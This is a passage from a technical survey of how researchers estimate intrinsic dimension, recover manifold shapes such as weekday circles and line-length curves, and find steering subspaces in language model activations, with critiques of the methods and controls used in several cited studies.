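In language models, using more distant neighbours can change what the estimate describes. Activations of the same noun lie close together (Section 2), and Osman and colleagues used this to predict where the change occurs. Each of their samples had N = 10,000 activations from n different nouns, with n ranging from one to 10,000, so each noun supplied N/n activations.

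If the neighbourhood size k is smaller than N/n, all the neighbours can be occurrences of one noun. The estimate then describes how context changes the activation of a single word. With a larger k, some neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe how different words lie relative to one another. The change should start at

n = N / k

The formula predicts the change at 625 nouns for k = 16 and about 20 for k = 512. Gride estimates from eight models changed where predicted, although the formula has no parameters fitted to the data. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave the same result on Qwen3-8B. Samples with fewer nouns gave higher estimates below the change and lower estimates above it.

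The same reasoning probably applies to anything else that makes activations cluster, including the trace they come from. If each of 40 traces supplies 5,000 activations, an estimate from each activation's 20 nearest neighbours may describe only the variation within single traces. It would then be of little use for studying how overthinking traces differ from concise ones. A researcher can check for this by counting how many of an activation's neighbours come from its own trace.

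### Profiles across layers

The best-known result from these estimators is that the estimated dimension peaks in the middle layers. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues described a rise and fall in transformers trained on proteins and images, and Cheng and colleagues later found a middle-layer peak in language models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ordinary text with TwoNN and added three models. All six models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, had a peak, and it broadly coincided with the layers from which simple classifiers could best extract information about grammar and meaning.

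*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports intrinsic dimension estimates for six smaller models. Each layer's estimate uses about 1,800 activations, taken at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. The peak values exclude the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

| Model | Ambient dimension | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, last layer |
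|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The ambient dimension nearly triples from the top of the table to the bottom, but the peak TwoNN estimate stays between 19 and 22. This fits the finding from section 2 that intrinsic dimension hardly depends on a model's width.

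Estimates range more widely on other prompts. The values quoted in section 2 from *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* come from multiple-choice questions put to 28 models. The hump was clearest in the vectors that each layer's small network adds to the residual stream, while estimates for the residual stream itself changed more gradually. On one set of science questions, accuracy rose most sharply just after the hump. This might mean that models compress information before they settle on an answer, but the paper treats the link only as a correlation.

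The estimates also depend on input length. Baroni and colleagues found the highest estimates for passages of 100 words, lower ones for sentences of 18 words, and the lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words, so they draw conclusions only from matched sentences. One set joined four clauses with "and", and the other joined the same clauses with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had higher estimates in all six models, usually from around the middle-layer peak onwards. Because the two sets have the same length and almost the same words, the difference between them is better evidence about the models than any single estimate.

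The peak also seems to persist across scales. Osman and colleagues saw it both when neighbourhoods contained one noun and when they contained many. They also saw a second, sharper peak in late layers, but only in samples close to n = N/k. Occurrences of the same noun are more spread out in those layers, so other nouns enter the neighbourhoods and the estimate no longer measures the same thing as in earlier layers. A researcher who tried only one sample might have mistaken this second peak for a stage of computation.

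### Estimates from reasoning traces

Several 2026 papers report dimensions for reasoning, but from very different samples. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, treated each answer as a separate sample. They recorded an activation at every generated token, for up to 15,000 tokens, and applied an estimator that also uses the distances among the 20 nearest neighbours. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, the estimate fell with depth, often below ten. Models with lower values did not consistently reason better.

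These values estimate how many coordinates are needed to locate a token within one answer. Different answers could occupy different regions, so a low value for every answer doesn't imply that all reasoning lies on one low-dimensional manifold.

One of the paper's control tests, which repeated the measurement after shuffling the order of the tokens in each trace, is also hard to interpret. The estimate depends only on the distances between activations, so shuffling stored activations cannot change it. The control is informative only if the activations came from running the model on the shuffled text.

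Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, pooled activations from different answers and found a dip in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, where other studies found a peak. They used the maximum-likelihood estimator on answers to 50 school mathematics problems, with at most 30 tokens from each. That covers little more than the opening of a solution, and openings tend to be alike. Zhang and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that the middle layers represent abstract rules more compactly. They may be right, but their sample differs too much from those in the studies that found a peak to tell from the estimates alone.

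Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports intrinsic dimension estimates of 15 to 25 for two Llama models across law, science, mathematics and code. Although the paper is about reasoning traces, these estimates come from the last token of the prompt, before reasoning begins. The paper contrasts them with the number of PCA directions needed to capture 95% of the variance, which is as high as 501. Three of the eight combinations of subject and model gave exactly 501, which suggests that the software stopped at a limit and that the true number may be higher.

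*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports an "intrinsic dimensionality" that stays constant from one reasoning step to the next. This figure is a linear dimension, because it counts the PCA directions needed to explain 80% of the variance. The ten-component result for overthinking is also a linear dimension.

Trace length can affect nearest-neighbour estimates, because a longer trace supplies more points and therefore closer neighbours. Similarly, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that length alone strongly affects measures of the shape of the path that activations follow during reasoning. Harder problems still produced different paths after they corrected for length. Since overthinking traces are usually long, a researcher should at least take equal numbers of activations from long and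 short traces when comparing them.

### Do the estimates fall short?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that all such estimates fail to track the true intrinsic dimension, even in relative terms. Their case has four parts, some stronger than others.

In a test on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew rapidly as the dimension rose. 5,000 points are too few to fill a high-dimensional ball densely, so even nearest neighbours are far apart. Neighbourhoods then extend past the edge of the ball, where there are no points.

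By a rough calculation, TwoNN should estimate a little over 50 dimensions for a 100-dimensional ball in this experiment, and a little over 200 for a 1,000-dimensional one. These are serious underestimates, but the error is not large enough to produce an estimate of 20 when the true dimension is 1,000.

Estimates can be even less accurate for other shapes. Huang, Chen and Chung simulated 70-dimensional points whose distances from the centre varied widely. Their starting method gave an estimate of 22.8, even though it is designed to correct the usual underestimate. When they divided out the differences in distance from the centre, the estimate rose to 71.9. Activations also vary in length, so it is worth repeating the estimate after rescaling them to a common length.

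The same paper offers some support for the shape of layer profiles. In four image classifiers, estimates from a corrected version of the method rose and fell across layers much like those from TwoNN and maximum likelihood. The values were far less stable than the shape, and at the peak, two ways of handling the angles gave estimates that differed by 100 to 214 dimensions.

### Can dimension rise from layer to layer?

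The central argument of Schulte and Rügamer is a theorem. It concerns functions that never stretch the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L, which mathematicians call Lipschitz functions. Most layers of neural networks are of this kind. (Standard attention is an exception, but it does qualify when its inputs stay within bounds, as they do in practice.)

The theorem uses a strict definition of dimension. Let p(r) be the probability that an activation falls within distance r of a point x. The dimension at x is the value that

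ln p(r) / ln r

approaches as r shrinks to zero. The proof then takes three steps:

1. A layer f sends everything within r of x to somewhere within Lr of f(x).
2. The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x.
3. As r shrinks, ln r grows without limit in size while ln L stays fixed, so the stretching stops mattering. The dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x.

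A layer can reduce the intrinsic dimension of its input but cannot increase it. Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of this dimension rise through the early layers of all three language models they tested, and they conclude that the estimates cannot be tracking the true dimension.

This conclusion doesn't follow for last-token activations. The theorem requires each layer's output to be a function of the activation it is compared with. But attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's new activation depends on the whole text, not just its own previous activation. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence when they explain why researchers choose the last token, but they still treat the rise as a contradiction.

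For example, suppose all the prompts have the same length and end in a full stop. In the embedding layer, every last-token activation is the same vector, so the set is a single point. After one layer of attention, the vectors differ according to the text before the full stop. The theorem allows the set to spread out in this way.

The theorem does apply to the activations of all the tokens taken together, so the dimension of the last-token set can never exceed that of the complete input. Within that limit, the last-token dimension may rise and fall from layer to layer.

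The argument works much better for convolutional image classifiers, where researchers usually record a layer's whole output. Estimates rise in those networks too, even among images of a single class, so the estimates there do not track the strict dimension.

A rising estimate can still reflect a real change, because a layer can amplify differences that were previously tiny. Imagine 1,000 points scattered through a sheet one unit wide and 0.001 units thick. Nearest neighbours are typically about 0.02 apart, so the thickness hardly affects their distances, and TwoNN gives about 2. If a layer makes the sheet 1,000 times thicker, TwoNN gives about 3. The sheet was strictly three-dimensional all along, but its thickness is now large enough to affect the distances between neighbours.

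### Does a finite vocabulary make the dimension zero?

Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the strict intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so one can list all finite texts, and a model produces a definite activation for each token of each text. The activations therefore form a set of separate points. In a small enough ball around one of them, the probability p(r) hardly changes as the radius r shrinks, so ln p(r) / ln r goes to zero.

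The proof is correct, but it weakens their other argument. If the true dimension is zero in every layer, no estimator could usefully track it, and the estimates cannot be missing a real rise or fall.

The strict definition also ignores structure at larger distances, which is what a researcher wants to know about. A sheet of dots spaced 0.001 apart has dimension zero, but at any radius well above 0.001, the number of dots within it grows with the square of the radius, as area does on a solid sheet. Even with texts of only 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and a sample of 10,000 is far too sparse to reach the distances at which the dimension would appear to be zero.

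The best reply to both arguments is that an estimate describes a sample at a chosen scale. It measures how many directions of variation are visible among the sampled activations at the distances between neighbours. This is a weaker claim than one about the dimension of a manifold, and it is meaningful only if the paper reports the sample and the scale. Schulte and Rügamer accept that the profiles capture something consistent about models, since independently trained networks share them, but explain them differently.

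### Do the estimates only measure the spread of variance?

They found that Gride estimates and the entropy of the eigenvalues follow very similar curves across layers. They therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over straight directions, which PCA already measures.

Distances between activations show how the dimension estimate and the entropy could be connected. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If two distances go from 1.0 and 1.2 to 5.0 and 5.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04, and the TwoNN estimate from that pair rises from about 5 to about 25. Multiplying every distance by five would not change the estimate, so the growing length of activations cannot explain the rise by itself. New variation in many directions can explain it, because such variation adds a similar amount to every squared distance,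 and it also raises the entropy.

The two measures can still give very different values. The curve in section 1 that winds through 100 coordinates has an effective rank of 100, but with enough points TwoNN would estimate its dimension as 1.

More seriously, a flat cloud can look like a thin manifold. Suppose 10,000 points follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.004 in each of 500 others. This cloud is flat, its true dimension is 510, and 480 directions are needed to capture 99% of its variance. Yet by a rough calculation, TwoNN would give a dimension of only about 25, because the ten high-variance directions account for most of the difference between near and far neighbours.

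This weakens the evidence for the curved version of reading (a). The flat cloud also produces a gap between linear and intrinsic dimension, though a smaller one than in section 2, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the set is strongly curved. The flat cloud could also explain why the estimate stays the same in wider models, since extra width might add only weak directions.

A researcher can test for this by drawing as many random points as there are activations from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, then applying the same estimator to them. The random points have the same PCA spectrum but no bends or clusters. If the activations give a much lower estimate than the random points, their covariance alone does not explain it. If the two estimates are close, the low estimate is not evidence of a curved manifold.

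### Is there a manifold at all?

Every estimator described here returns a number for any set of points, whether or not the points lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson et al., 2025) tests the manifold assumption on the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. According to Mabrok's summary, these vectors do not fit a manifold, or even a fibre bundle, which is a more general structure.

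The result concerns only the embedding layer, whereas claims about overthinking concern later layers, where activations also carry context. Mabrok argues that manifolds appear once the layers begin to process the text. One piece of evidence is that the TwoNN and maximum likelihood estimates disagree in the embedding layer but follow each other closely from the first layer onwards.

This agreement is weak evidence, because both estimators rest on the same assumption about how points fill a neighbourhood. Two flat sheets that cross are not a manifold, but both estimators would give about 2 because nearly all the points lie away from the crossing.

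## Recovering the shape of a manifold

A line, a circle, a spiral and a set of separate arcs all have dimension 1, so a dimension estimate can't distinguish them. To find out which shape a set of activations forms, most researchers choose a variable they can label, such as the day of the week, and look at how the activations change with it.

### From averages to a curve

The usual procedure has four steps:

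1. Write prompts that vary the chosen variable and little else, and record the activation at the same kind of token in each.
2. Average the activations for each value of the variable, which leaves one point per value.
3. Use PCA to reduce these points to a few dimensions.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the points in order (or a surface, if there are two variables), and test it on values left out of the fit.

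In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each of the seven weekdays into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day. They joined the seven averages in the full activation space with a closed spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, and used PCA mainly for pictures.

A spline of this kind passes through all seven averages wherever they lie, so its fit is not evidence that they form a circle. The order of the days is better evidence, because the shortest of the 360 possible closed loops through the averages was the one in calendar order.

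Researchers can check the curve's accuracy between the averages by leaving some values out. With 150 values, they can omit every tenth one, fit the curve to the rest and measure how far the omitted averages fall from it. This doesn't work well for the seven weekdays, because omitting even one leaves too wide a gap to interpolate reliably with a smooth curve.

### Circles for weekdays and months

The best-known shapes in language models are the circles that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). Starting without labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. They grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. The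 days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, as did the months in another.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions. The first direction showed how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is more like a cone.

A flat pattern could also be two unrelated features plotted together. Engels and colleagues tested whether any rotation of the plot could split it into two independent coordinates, like latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle can't be split either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, those for days of the week, months, and twentieth-century years all ranked in the top 28 on these tests.

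Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a clear shape doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map from the top five PCA directions to a circle, on which day number α has the coordinates

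cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)

They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

The map would be weak evidence by itself. Seven averages span at most six dimensions once centred, and if they span all six, a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, in any order. With five dimensions, it can still come close. But the circle also appears in ordinary PCA plots, which use no labels, and this is much stronger evidence.

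### Scoring rival shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which scores each candidate shape, such as a circle, a semicircle or a set of clusters. These scores let researchers compare how well the shapes fit, which they can't do from a plot.

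The researcher first turns each shape into a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For dates, g is the gap between two dates on a scale where 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.

| Shape | Target distance | 1 January to 31 December | 1 January to 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | g | 1 | 0.5 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πg/2) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Circle | 2 sin(πg) | 0 | 2 |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

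SMDS then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations x into a few dimensions so that their distances match these targets d. It minimises the sum, over all pairs of activations, of

(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

The score comes from activations that played no part in choosing W. It is called the stress:

S = sum of (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / sum of dᵢⱼ²

S is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a projection that sends every activation to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

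The experiments tested models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on short stories about three people. Each person did something at a stated time, and the prompt ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". At the end of the prompt, the activations for dates fitted a circle best. When the cue was about who was born in a particular season, the same stories produced clusters. So the shape depends on both the information and how the model is about to use it.

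Durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line, on which the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a week to a month. Tiblias and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact, because the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically.

Candidate shapes often get similar scores. For the locations of cities, a sphere scored 2.29 in Llama-3.2-3B and the next best shape 2.12. The researchers had to repeat the comparison on 500 resampled sets of data to separate the candidates for dates and times. SMDS compares only the shapes it is given, so the best-scoring shape may still fit poorly.

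A control with randomised labels scored about 0.5 on durations, against 2.2 to 2.6 for the real labels, which rules out simple overfitting. But several different shapes can still score well on the same activations. Suppose the activations form four tight groups that span three dimensions. A linear map can send these groups to the corners of a tetrahedron, the corners of a square or four equally spaced points on a line. All three shapes will score well on held-out prompts, because each prompt's activation lies near its own group and is therefore mapped close to the right point.

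Randomising the labels prompt by prompt would miss this, because it breaks up the groups. A stricter control keeps the groups and shuffles their values, for example by labelling every Monday prompt "Thursday" and every Thursday prompt "Sunday". If the circle still scores well, its score does not depend on the order of the days. Holding out every prompt for some of the values is stricter still.

### The curve that tracks line length

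Some variables have enough values to trace a curve in detail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. To do this well, the model must track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

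A linear probe could predict the character count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The activations could still lie on a curve. A probe would do just as well on points along a spiral staircase, because height alone gives each point's position.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six PCA directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, rather like a helix. Changing an activation's position within them also changed where the model broke the line.

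Bending separates close values without making the activations very long. Suppose a model has to mark 150 counts with vectors no longer than 1. The gap between neighbouring counts then depends on the shape:

| Shape | Dimensions | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t), scaled to length 1 | 6 | 0.090 |

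The six-dimensional curve puts neighbouring counts nearly seven times as far apart as the line does, so the same amount of noise causes less confusion between them. (Both loops put count 150 next to count 1, which an open curve would avoid.) Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them even better, but would take 150 dimensions.

The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On the six-dimensional curve, the cosine similarity is −1/3 for points a quarter of a turn apart but rises to 0 for points a third of a turn apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call ringing, in Claude's activations.

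Bending also makes it easier to compare two numbers. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model must compare the character count with the line width, and attention compares vectors by multiplying them together. If both numbers were represented along straight lines, the result would be proportional to the product of the two numbers, which has no peak where they are nearly equal. If they are represented along curves, an attention head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The result then peaks just before the line is full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they can distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone could not do.

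T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the line-breaking set-up with openly available models. It reports features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line, much like those in Claude.

### What distance along a manifold means

If a model places years along a curve, does the distance between two years on it mean anything? Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proved that it does under two assumptions. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years on a timeline or hues on a colour wheel. Their first assumption is that every value has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The second is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

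cosine similarity = g(d²)

Here g is some smooth function that falls as d grows from zero. The rest follows in three steps:

1. For two vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity).
2. When d is small, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number.
3. The distance between u and v is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times d.

Every short step is stretched by the same factor. A long path is made of short steps, so its length on the manifold is also √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the concept. This factor is 1 for a circle and about 2.16 for the six-dimensional curve above, where the slope is −7/3. The gap between neighbours in the table is therefore 2.16 times as large for the curve as for the circle.

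The result applies to distances along the manifold. Cosine similarity between far-apart values can still mislead, as ringing shows.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small, after isolating the relevant features with a sparse autoencoder. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points through these links. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances were not proportional to the number of years between two dates, because recent years were more spread out.

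They then tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and distances on it correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is impressive, but they chose this scale after the first one had failed on the same data, so it needs testing on another model. Dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97, and colours gave a weaker fit. Both results came from an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, so they are less direct evidence about activations.

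They also found that two-dimensional plots can hide part of the shape. In Mistral 7B, the circles for weekdays and months rise and fall in a third dimension, which the usual view from above doesn't show.

Nearest-neighbour links can join two stretches of a curve that pass close to each other. A single such link creates a short cut, which makes many of the measured distances much too small. Modell and colleagues report that researchers often have to remove these links by hand. Repeating the measurement with more and fewer neighbours can help reveal short cuts, since distances that change abruptly probably depend on one.

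### Finding shapes without choosing a variable

Nobody has a list of all the variables a model represents, so researchers would like to find manifolds without labels. Sparse autoencoders seem a natural tool, but they are built from straight directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which such directions can represent a curved set:

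- **Capture.** The same few features are active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths serve as coordinates.
- **Shattering.** Each feature covers its own patch, and features for different patches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution.** Many features cover patches of different sizes that overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The first experiments used autoencoders trained on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. As the number of features allowed to be active at once increased, the results went from shattering to capture to dilution. Capture was best at about four active features.

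They then tested five common types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took far more features than it has linear dimensions. On the manifold for years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives temperature as another example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Someone reading the labels one by one would probably not guess that they belong to a single scale.

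To put the pieces together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active at the same time. They set s to +1 for an active feature and −1 for an inactive one, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the resulting patterns:

P(pattern) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. It is positive if they tend to be active together and strongly negative if they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Thursday might. Both kinds of link can indicate a shared manifold, so the method groups features with strong links of either sign.

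In a very small test, on nine features from three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), the Ising method separated the manifolds clearly. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also separated them clearly. Grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed because features for distant patches of a curve can point in quite different directions. When applied to a whole autoencoder, the Ising method recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

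Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping unreliable because many features respond to several unrelated things. The method may be most useful for suggesting variables that a researcher can then test with labelled prompts.

### Arcs that come from PCA

PCA can plot data as an arc even when nothing in the data corresponds to the bend. Ecologists have known this for decades as the horseshoe effect. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes it as a straight gradient appearing as a curve. The effect arises whenever items in a sequence resemble their neighbours and become less similar the further apart they are.

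Suppose position in the sequence runs from t = −1 to t = 1. The first PCA direction then roughly follows sin(πt/2), which rises steadily from one end to the other. The second roughly follows cos(πt), which is high in the middle and low at both ends. But

cos(πt) = 1 − 2 sin²(πt/2)

so the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the plot is a parabola. This is why the random walks in section 2 look like smooth curves under PCA. The arch has an apparent turning point in the middle, although nothing special happens there in the walk.

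Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that simple word vectors trained on such statistics must have wave-shaped PCA coordinates, so months form a circle and years form a curve with ripples. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model both matched this prediction. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

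The circles in language models are therefore real, but a model may learn them from word statistics without using them to calculate. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles but fails at calendar arithmetic.

A researcher can check an arc by running PCA on artificial data in which similarity fades with distance at the same rate, but which has no other structure. If the same arc appears, the fading similarity is enough to explain the bend. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, a study of gene activity, made a similar comparison and found a horseshoe in simulated data when the samples changed gradually, but not when they fell into separate blocks. So an arc is evidence of gradual change, though not of a turning point. Comparing distances in the full activation space helps to tell a closed loop from an arch. If the months of the year form a loop,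 December is closer to January than June is.

For reasoning traces, averaging the activations at each step number and applying PCA will probably produce an arc whatever the model is doing.

### What averages hide

Activations may not occur all along a smooth curve drawn through their averages. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday circle is continuous, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral 7B's activations towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted them towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but stated clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

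Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. Averaging the activations from such prompts could give a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, where hardly any single activation lies.

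The best check is to plot individual activations from ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday. At first the activations for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. To remove the effect of the preceding text, they ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters with little between them.

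They conclude that the weekday "circle" is seven separate states arranged in a ring. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous variables such as colour or temperature may well behave differently. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues found that probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so single activations probably scatter around the curve of averages by more than the gap between neighbouring counts.

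### Choosing the variable

Averages show only what changes with the variable the researcher chose. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing without looking at the model's features and made little progress. They later concluded that they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. Some concepts, such as emotions, have no agreed scale, and proposed maps of emotion depend on which scale the researcher adopts.

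The opposite mistake is to attribute a clear curve to the wrong variable. If two variables rise together, averaging activations at each value of one will also trace the curve that belongs to the other. In a reasoning trace, the token position, the number of completed steps and the model's confidence may all rise together, while the number of remaining steps falls. A curve attributed to "progress towards overthinking" could actually reflect any of these variables.

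To separate quantities that vary together, researchers can vary one while holding the others fixed. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, so the same character count occurred at different distances from the end of the line, and they could study the two quantities separately. A similar study of overthinking would compare activations at the same token position between traces that have already reached a correct answer and traces that have not, with problems of similar difficulty in both groups.

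## Finding and testing the subspace of a behaviour

Behaviours such as refusing a request or rechecking an answer have no natural scale, unlike the days of the week. Researchers therefore usually compare activations from examples with and without the behaviour, and look for directions that separate the two sets. They then change activations along those directions to see whether the behaviour changes.

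### From matched examples to a subspace

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Build pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible.
2. Record an activation at the same layer and the same kind of token in both examples, and subtract one from the other.
3. Find a single direction, either by averaging these differences or by training a probe.
4. Extend the direction to a subspace of k directions.
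5. Edit activations within the subspace on new prompts, and raise k until control over the behaviour stops improving.

With n pairs, where h⁺ has the behaviour and h⁻ does not, averaging gives the difference-in-means direction:

r = (1/n) × sum of (h⁺ − h⁻)

A probe instead learns a vector w and a number b that make this formula as accurate as possible:

probability of the behaviour = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

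The vector w then serves as the direction.

In an October 2026 study of refusal, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of getting k directions from the differences. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k perpendicular directions that capture as much as possible of the differences' total squared length. PCA does the same after subtracting the average difference. K-means sorts the differences into k groups and uses the average of each group, so with one group it gives the difference-in-means direction.

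Subtracting the average is essential when using PCA to describe a set of activations, but it can be a mistake when using PCA on the differences between pairs. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). SVD's leading direction is the first axis, which is the change both pairs share. PCA first subtracts the average, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it finds only the second axis and misses the shared change. This could explain why PCA worked less well than the other two methods on one of the two models Wang and colleagues tested.

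To edit activations, let V be a matrix whose k columns are the directions, made perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The projection onto the subspace is P = VVᵀ. The two basic edits are:

- **Adding:** h′ = h + Va, where a lists the k strengths.
- **Projecting out:** h′ = (I − P)h.

With a single unit direction v, projecting out becomes h′ = h − (v·h)v, which sets the component along v to zero. If that component normally lies between 4 and 6, zero is off-manifold, and any change in behaviour could come from leaving the manifold. A gentler edit, h′ = h − P(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation, moves the component to its average value.

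### How many directions are enough?

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. They score each edit by the share of responses that change as intended and stay coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if the scores for both adding and projecting out rise until the number of dimensions, k, reaches t and then level off.

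The result depends on how the researcher found the directions. If control levels off at three PCA directions, a better method might need only one, so three is an upper limit on the number needed. If control levels off at a low score, the method has missed some of the useful directions.

Changing some variables requires steering along many directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports attempts to change the direction of motion that a video model represents. Steering along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, hardly better than the 90° expected from guessing. Steering along all the probe directions at layer 8 brought the error below 0.5°.

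### Controls

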